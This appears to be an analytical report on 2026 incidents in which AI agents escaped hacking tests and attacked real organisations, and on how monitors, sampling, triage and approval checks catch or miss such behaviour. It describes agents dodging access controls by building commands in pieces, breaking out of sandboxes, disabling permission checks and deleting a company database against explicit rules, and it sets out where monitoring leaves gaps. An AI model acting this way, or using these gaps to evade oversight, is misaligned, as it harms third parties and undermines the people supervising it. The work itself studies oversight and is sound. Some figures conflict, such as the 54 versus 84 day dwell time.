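| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July | 5 days at most | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
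| OpenAI agent at Services Australia | 19 June | OpenAI, searching old logs | By 12 August | 54 days | To the agency 10 September, to the public late September |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | April onwards | Probably Anthropic, searching old logs | – | – | 30 July |
| Google model at three companies | May | – | – | – | By late September |
| Meta models | – | – | – | – | By 26 August |
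| Attempt on an Education Department site | – | Transluce | By 25 September | None, as the attack failed | 25 September |

The figure in the first row depends on whose discovery counts. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, nine days after it began. Counting from 26 May, when agents first got out to the internet, the alert of 19 July came after 54 days. OpenAI could also claim that it detected the problem on 26 May, because an internal team saw it that day. That claim would be flattering in the same way as the pump company's figure, which counted an alert that nobody had understood.

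Hugging Face detected its intrusion in less than 9 days, Mandiant's 2025 median for intrusions that victims' own staff found. Services Australia received a warning after 84 days, more than three times the median of 25 days for intrusions that outsiders reported. Two cases are too few to show whether organisations discover AI agents faster or more slowly than human intruders.

The long dwell times are also partly due to how the cases were found. When a company searches its old logs, the dwell times it finds depend on the date of the search. Suppose a company's agents break into other organisations at an even rate for 120 days, and the company then searches its records and finds every case. The median dwell time is 60 days. If it had searched after 90 days, the median would have been 45. Neither figure measures how well its monitoring worked, because the monitoring caught nothing either way.

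OpenAI's search began after 20 July, so any intrusion from 18 June that it found would have had a dwell time of more than a month. If its continuing reviews find other cases from the spring, their dwell times will be longer still, even if monitoring has improved.

The Medicare intrusion would probably not have appeared in Mandiant's figures. The agent was active for about an hour and nobody at the agency noticed, so the agency would have had no reason to call an investigator. Similar intrusions by people are mostly missing from the statistics, but the agent's operator kept a full record and later read it. Dwell times for AI agents can therefore look worse than those for people because more of the long ones are discovered.

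The comparison also leaves out how such cases would fit Mandiant's categories. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was responsible for the intruder and gave the warning, so the closest category would be intrusions that attackers announce themselves, usually to demand a ransom. But OpenAI had no such motive to warn the agency quickly, and the agency had no other source of information until 10 September.

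## Can automated monitors read AI agents' logs in time?

One person would have needed 583 hours to read what OpenAI's agents posted to their message board around the attack on Hugging Face. The posts arrived over about five days, so to keep up, OpenAI would have needed to know that the board existed and to have about five people reading at any moment, which would take 21 employees working in shifts.

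Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitoring system covered tens of millions of its coding agents' sessions in five months. That is at least 20 million sessions, or about 133,000 a day. At one minute per session, reading them all would take 278 people working eight hours every day. So a program has to read the logs first, and people can read only what it passes on.

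### How a monitor works

Software gives the monitor an agent's log and a description of the behaviour to look for, such as bypassing an access control. The monitor returns a judgement, often a category and a severity rating, and the software sends the serious cases to a person.

A monitor's input limits what it can notice. In its April 2026 alignment risk update, Anthropic describes two monitors for its staff's use of AI. One reads only what the agent wrote at a given step, including its reasoning. The other also reads the agent's context, such as the user's request and the results of earlier steps. If an agent deletes a folder, the first monitor can see the deletion, but only the second can check whether the user asked for it.

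A monitor can read the log after a session ends, while the agent is working, or when the agent proposes an action but before the action runs. Reading after the session is slow when sessions are long. If a session lasts L hours, the agent does harm a hours into it, and the monitor reads the log m hours after it ends, the delay between the harm and the reading is

(L − a) + m.

If a monitor reads an agent's log half an hour after the session ends, the delay is 7.5 hours for harm done one hour into an eight-hour session. For harm done in a five-minute session, the delay is at most 35 minutes.

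### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

The system Tarre describes used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It read the full conversation and the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results within 30 minutes of the end of a session. OpenAI said in March 2026 that faster reviews might eventually allow checks before an action runs.

In five months, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, or at most one for every 20,000 sessions, which a small team can investigate properly.

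A short queue is reassuring only if the monitor misses little, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate in real use. It found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but Tarre doesn't say how many there were. If there were 20, a monitor that missed 14 per cent of such cases would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of catching them all (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Employees also report only what they notice, so the comparison is weak evidence about misbehaviour that is hard to see. The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test with an agent that tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said this test was easier than real work in several respects.

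One flagged case shows why it helps to read a whole session. An agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round it. It disguised suspicious content and built a command in small pieces, so that no single step looked dangerous. Eventually it switched to a method that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

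The monitor did not cover less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic, mainly because some staff used unusual or local setups. That figure is for coding agents in internal use and excludes the tests from which agents broke into Hugging Face four months later.

### Sampling and triage at Anthropic

Anthropic's monitors read just a sample of much of the traffic. One monitor reads only the agent's output. It covers every step with extended reasoning from the most common agent software and sends whatever it flags to a fuller monitor. The fuller monitor also takes random samples, at rates that depend on the kind of traffic. The table gives the chance that the fuller monitor would sample at least one step of a session, assuming it picks each step independently.

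| Traffic | Share sampled | Session of 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by the most common agent software | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Other internal traffic that shows tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| All traffic | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

Monitors may miss a harmful action even in a session they sample, because a step taken before the action cannot reveal it. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. The incidents occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with different models, deliberately giving them internet access, and in ten runs the agents acted against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17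 of the 19 actions. If each of the ten runs had 100 steps, a 0.2 per cent sample would have had an 86 per cent chance of including at least one step from them, but only an 18 per cent chance of including one from any particular run.

People review only a small share of what the monitors flag. The April version of the fuller monitor flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary internal traffic. A second stage discards 95 per cent of those flags as likely false alarms, then summarises the rest and picks out the most worrying. Researchers read about 50 sessions a week. In two incidents an agent deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither flag reached a person. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage concentrated on a list of severe risks. Recording and detection worked but triage failed, as at Target in 2013, although here software did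 the triage.

In a third deletion, there was nothing to triage because the Anthropic employee involved was using AI without logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. According to rud.is, people found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a log.

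Long logs can also make a monitor less accurate. Anthropic tested the April version of its monitor on 20 hard cases, running it three times on each. The monitor caught 87 per cent of them on their own, 63 per cent when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came first (a token is a word or part of one), and 32 per cent when another 200,000 tokens followed the case. Anthropic considers the last arrangement less realistic, because in practice it runs the monitor many times within a session. On a larger set that included real incidents, the monitor caught 87 per cent whether the harmless text was 200,000 or 400,000 tokens long. Length therefore seems to matter most when the misbehaviour is hard to recognise, though 20 cases are too few to estimate how much.

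### How quickly AI can search old logs

A search of logs can produce results within a day once someone looks for the right thing. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its hacking tests on 23 July. The same day, it found some in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. The earliest incidents were in April, so Anthropic learned of them 84 to 113 days after they happened.

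The delay came from gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic logged most evaluation runs, but it acknowledged in its April update that its monitoring left out most evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards for tests run by outside partners. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted the July search, and by then Anthropic knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

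thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses the episode against Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models misbehaved badly. By thezvi's count, agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times in these tests and hacked real websites in three incidents. Nobody noticed until the search.

Three in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, which is another example of the base-rate problem. A monitor that flagged 1 per cent of the runs, as Anthropic's did with ordinary traffic, would produce about 1,410 flags, at most three of them real. A random 1 per cent sample would have had a 3 per cent chance of including any of the three. The open internet connection would have been much easier to find than the break-ins. The tests were supposed to be sealed, so a single successful connection to an outside address would have revealed the fault, perhaps before any agent had hacked anything.

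A larger search shows how much text a model can cover. For eleven months, Anthropic mistakenly left off the filters that block dangerous biology requests for people employed to give feedback on its models. The same setting stopped flags from being logged. By the time Anthropic noticed, about 50,000 people had held some 133 million exchanges, which would take about 1.1 million hours to read at 30 seconds each. Anthropic had a model search the transcripts it had kept, and rud.is reports that 62 were flagged, excluding those of people testing the safeguards. None showed worrying misuse. The search cannot establish how many transcripts with such misuse the model missed.

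A model's logs still need to be read even if it was tested before release. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as in these incidents, and it expects monitoring to become harder as models advance.

### OpenAI's targets after July

OpenAI has since set a limit of 30 minutes for its monitors to notify security and research staff after detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also developing software that would stop a test if nobody answered the page.

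If everyone meets the targets, the activity stops within an hour of detection. The second limit matters more than the first because staff who are unsure would now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they could let it continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. The earlier comparison of harms supports this change for tests, since pausing one for a few hours does little harm, while the attack on Hugging Face affected another company's production systems.

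The rule still depends on what staff count as a false alarm. The June alert was about scanning inside the network, and responders correctly traced it to a hacking test. Someone who treats "it belongs to a test" as proof of a false alarm would make the same decision under the new rule. Anthropic has had a similar problem with its training tasks, where reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false and flawed tasks stayed in training for longer. By spring 2026 flags were also arriving faster than people could judge them, and in April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

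### Would the new monitor have stopped the July breach?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The first data left Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. If OpenAI had then responded as quickly as it did on 19 July, the tests would have stopped about 18 hours before the first data left. Under the new targets, they would have stopped about 23 hours before.

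The evidence by then made the claim plausible. On 9 July two agents had separately taken full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. That evening agents used leaked passwords to store files with an outside company. Agents also described such steps openly in their reasoning.

The number of agents also helped the defenders. About 50 joined the message board in its first few hours, so a monitor that recognised the problem in only 10 per cent of their logs would have had a 99.5 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The same monitor would have had a 10 per cent chance of catching the Medicare intrusion, which involved a single agent.

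But the claim comes from the company that built the monitor, and it does not include a false alarm rate. OpenAI made the claim after learning what the agents had done, and it acknowledges improving its searches for this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". The agents were also taking a hacking test, so their logs were full of activity that would look alarming elsewhere. If OpenAI launched 24,000 agents and the monitor flagged 1 per cent of them for reasons unrelated to the breach, staff would have had to judge 240 false alerts within a few days.

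After an alert, responders still have to decide what to do, and in June they let the run continue although they knew about the message board. The new monitor would probably have given OpenAI enough time. Whether staff would have used that time depends on the pause rule, which OpenAI wrote after the breach.

### A deletion in nine seconds

Some harm happens too quickly for anyone to respond to an alert. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to the cloud provider Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* attributes this account to Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder.

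The agent had run into a problem with a password or key during a routine task. It found an access token with far wider powers than anyone at the company realised and used it to delete a storage volume. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Landymore writes that Railway restored all the data, but Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says that some of it could not be fully recovered.

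OpenAI's 30-minute target is 200 times as long as the deletion took. A monitor reading the log during the session might have reacted earlier, when the agent looked for a token or decided to delete something, but none of these accounts gives the time between those steps and the deletion command.

Several simpler measures would probably have worked without anyone reading a log. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. The token could have had narrower permissions, and the backups could have been stored outside the volume that the agent deleted.

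Crane had also given the agent explicit safety rules, which it broke. Techzine concludes that rules in an agent's instructions are not enforceable controls. OpenAI, however, found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the hacking test. Both findings can be true, because if instructions cut a failure from one session in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a company that runs a million sessions would still expect ten failures.

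### Review afterwards or approval beforehand

The table compares kinds of review with three incidents, assuming the monitor recognises the problem. For the Hugging Face incident, the time runs from the agents' first internet access to the first data theft.

| Kind of review | PocketOS: 9 seconds | Medicare portal: about 1 hour | Hugging Face: 76.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before each risky action | In time | In time | In time |
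| Reading during the session, with a pause within an hour of detection | Too late | Probably too late | In time |
| Reading within 30 minutes of the session's end | Too late | Too late, unless the session had ended before the harm | In time if sessions are shorter than about three days |
| Reading once a week | Too late | Usually too late | In time in under half of cases |

The case for fast review after an agent acts is that most harm is slow or reversible. Anthropic made this case in April, arguing that its monitors would probably detect most dangerous actions, and that it could undo many of them or accept the small damage in return for learning about the problem. Later review also doesn't slow the agent down, and it can reveal patterns that no single action shows, such as the command that OpenAI's agent built in pieces. Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers' systems only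 by comparing many requests over time, and rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days for this purpose.

Anthropic adds a mathematical argument that a misaligned model would probably attack repeatedly, which would give the monitor several chances to catch it. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks on each with probability p, independently. The probability of exactly one attack is

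n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is greatest when p = 1/n. For large n the maximum is about 37 per cent. So there is at least a 63 per cent chance that the model either never attacks or attacks more than once.

But that 63 per cent includes the cases in which the model never attacks, where there is nothing to detect. At p = 1/n, the chance of no attack is about 37 per cent, of exactly one attack 37 per cent, and of two or more 26 per cent. If the model attacks at all, it therefore has a 58 per cent chance of doing so only once. This chance is higher for rarer attacks, and is about 95 per cent if the model attacks on average once in ten sets of opportunities. The argument therefore provides little reassurance about a rare attack that does permanent damage the first time.

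Those who want actions approved before they run point to cases like PocketOS, where damage takes seconds and may be permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved in this direction. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions before they run, and blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary tests on logs from the Hugging Face incident, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session. Since July, Anthropic has used a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to detect attempts to break out of a test. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

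The main objection to having a person approve an agent's actions is the time it takes. If an agent takes 200 actions in a session and a person spends a minute approving each one, the approvals take more than three hours. The person would probably soon approve everything without reading it, as Axelsson expected of security officers with too many alarms. If only actions such as deletions and connections to new outside systems need approval, and these make up 2 per cent of the total, the person gets four requests.

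Requiring a person's approval is easy to justify for those few actions. If an approval takes one minute and a wrong deletion causes a 30-hour (1,800-minute) outage, approval is worthwhile when more than about one deletion in 1,800 is a mistake. This assumes that the person would recognise the mistake and that a minute of an employee's time matters as much as a minute of outage. Since an outage also affects customers, the real threshold is probably lower. But outside working hours an agent may wait until morning for an answer, so companies will often prefer a second model for actions that can be undone.

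The two approaches therefore suit different actions. Deleting a database or using a newly found password on someone else's system needs a check first. An edit to a file with a saved earlier version can be reviewed afterward, provided the review comes before anything irreversible depends on the edit. Agents may also alter their records or hide their reasoning, which would weaken any monitor that relies on either.

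### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Users must also monitor the system and assign people to oversee it. But the Act sets no deadline for reading the logs, so a company could store them for six months and not read them until after an accident.

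OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion after 54 days, so six months would have been long enough. However, the duty generally does not cover research and testing before a system goes on the market, which is when the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations.
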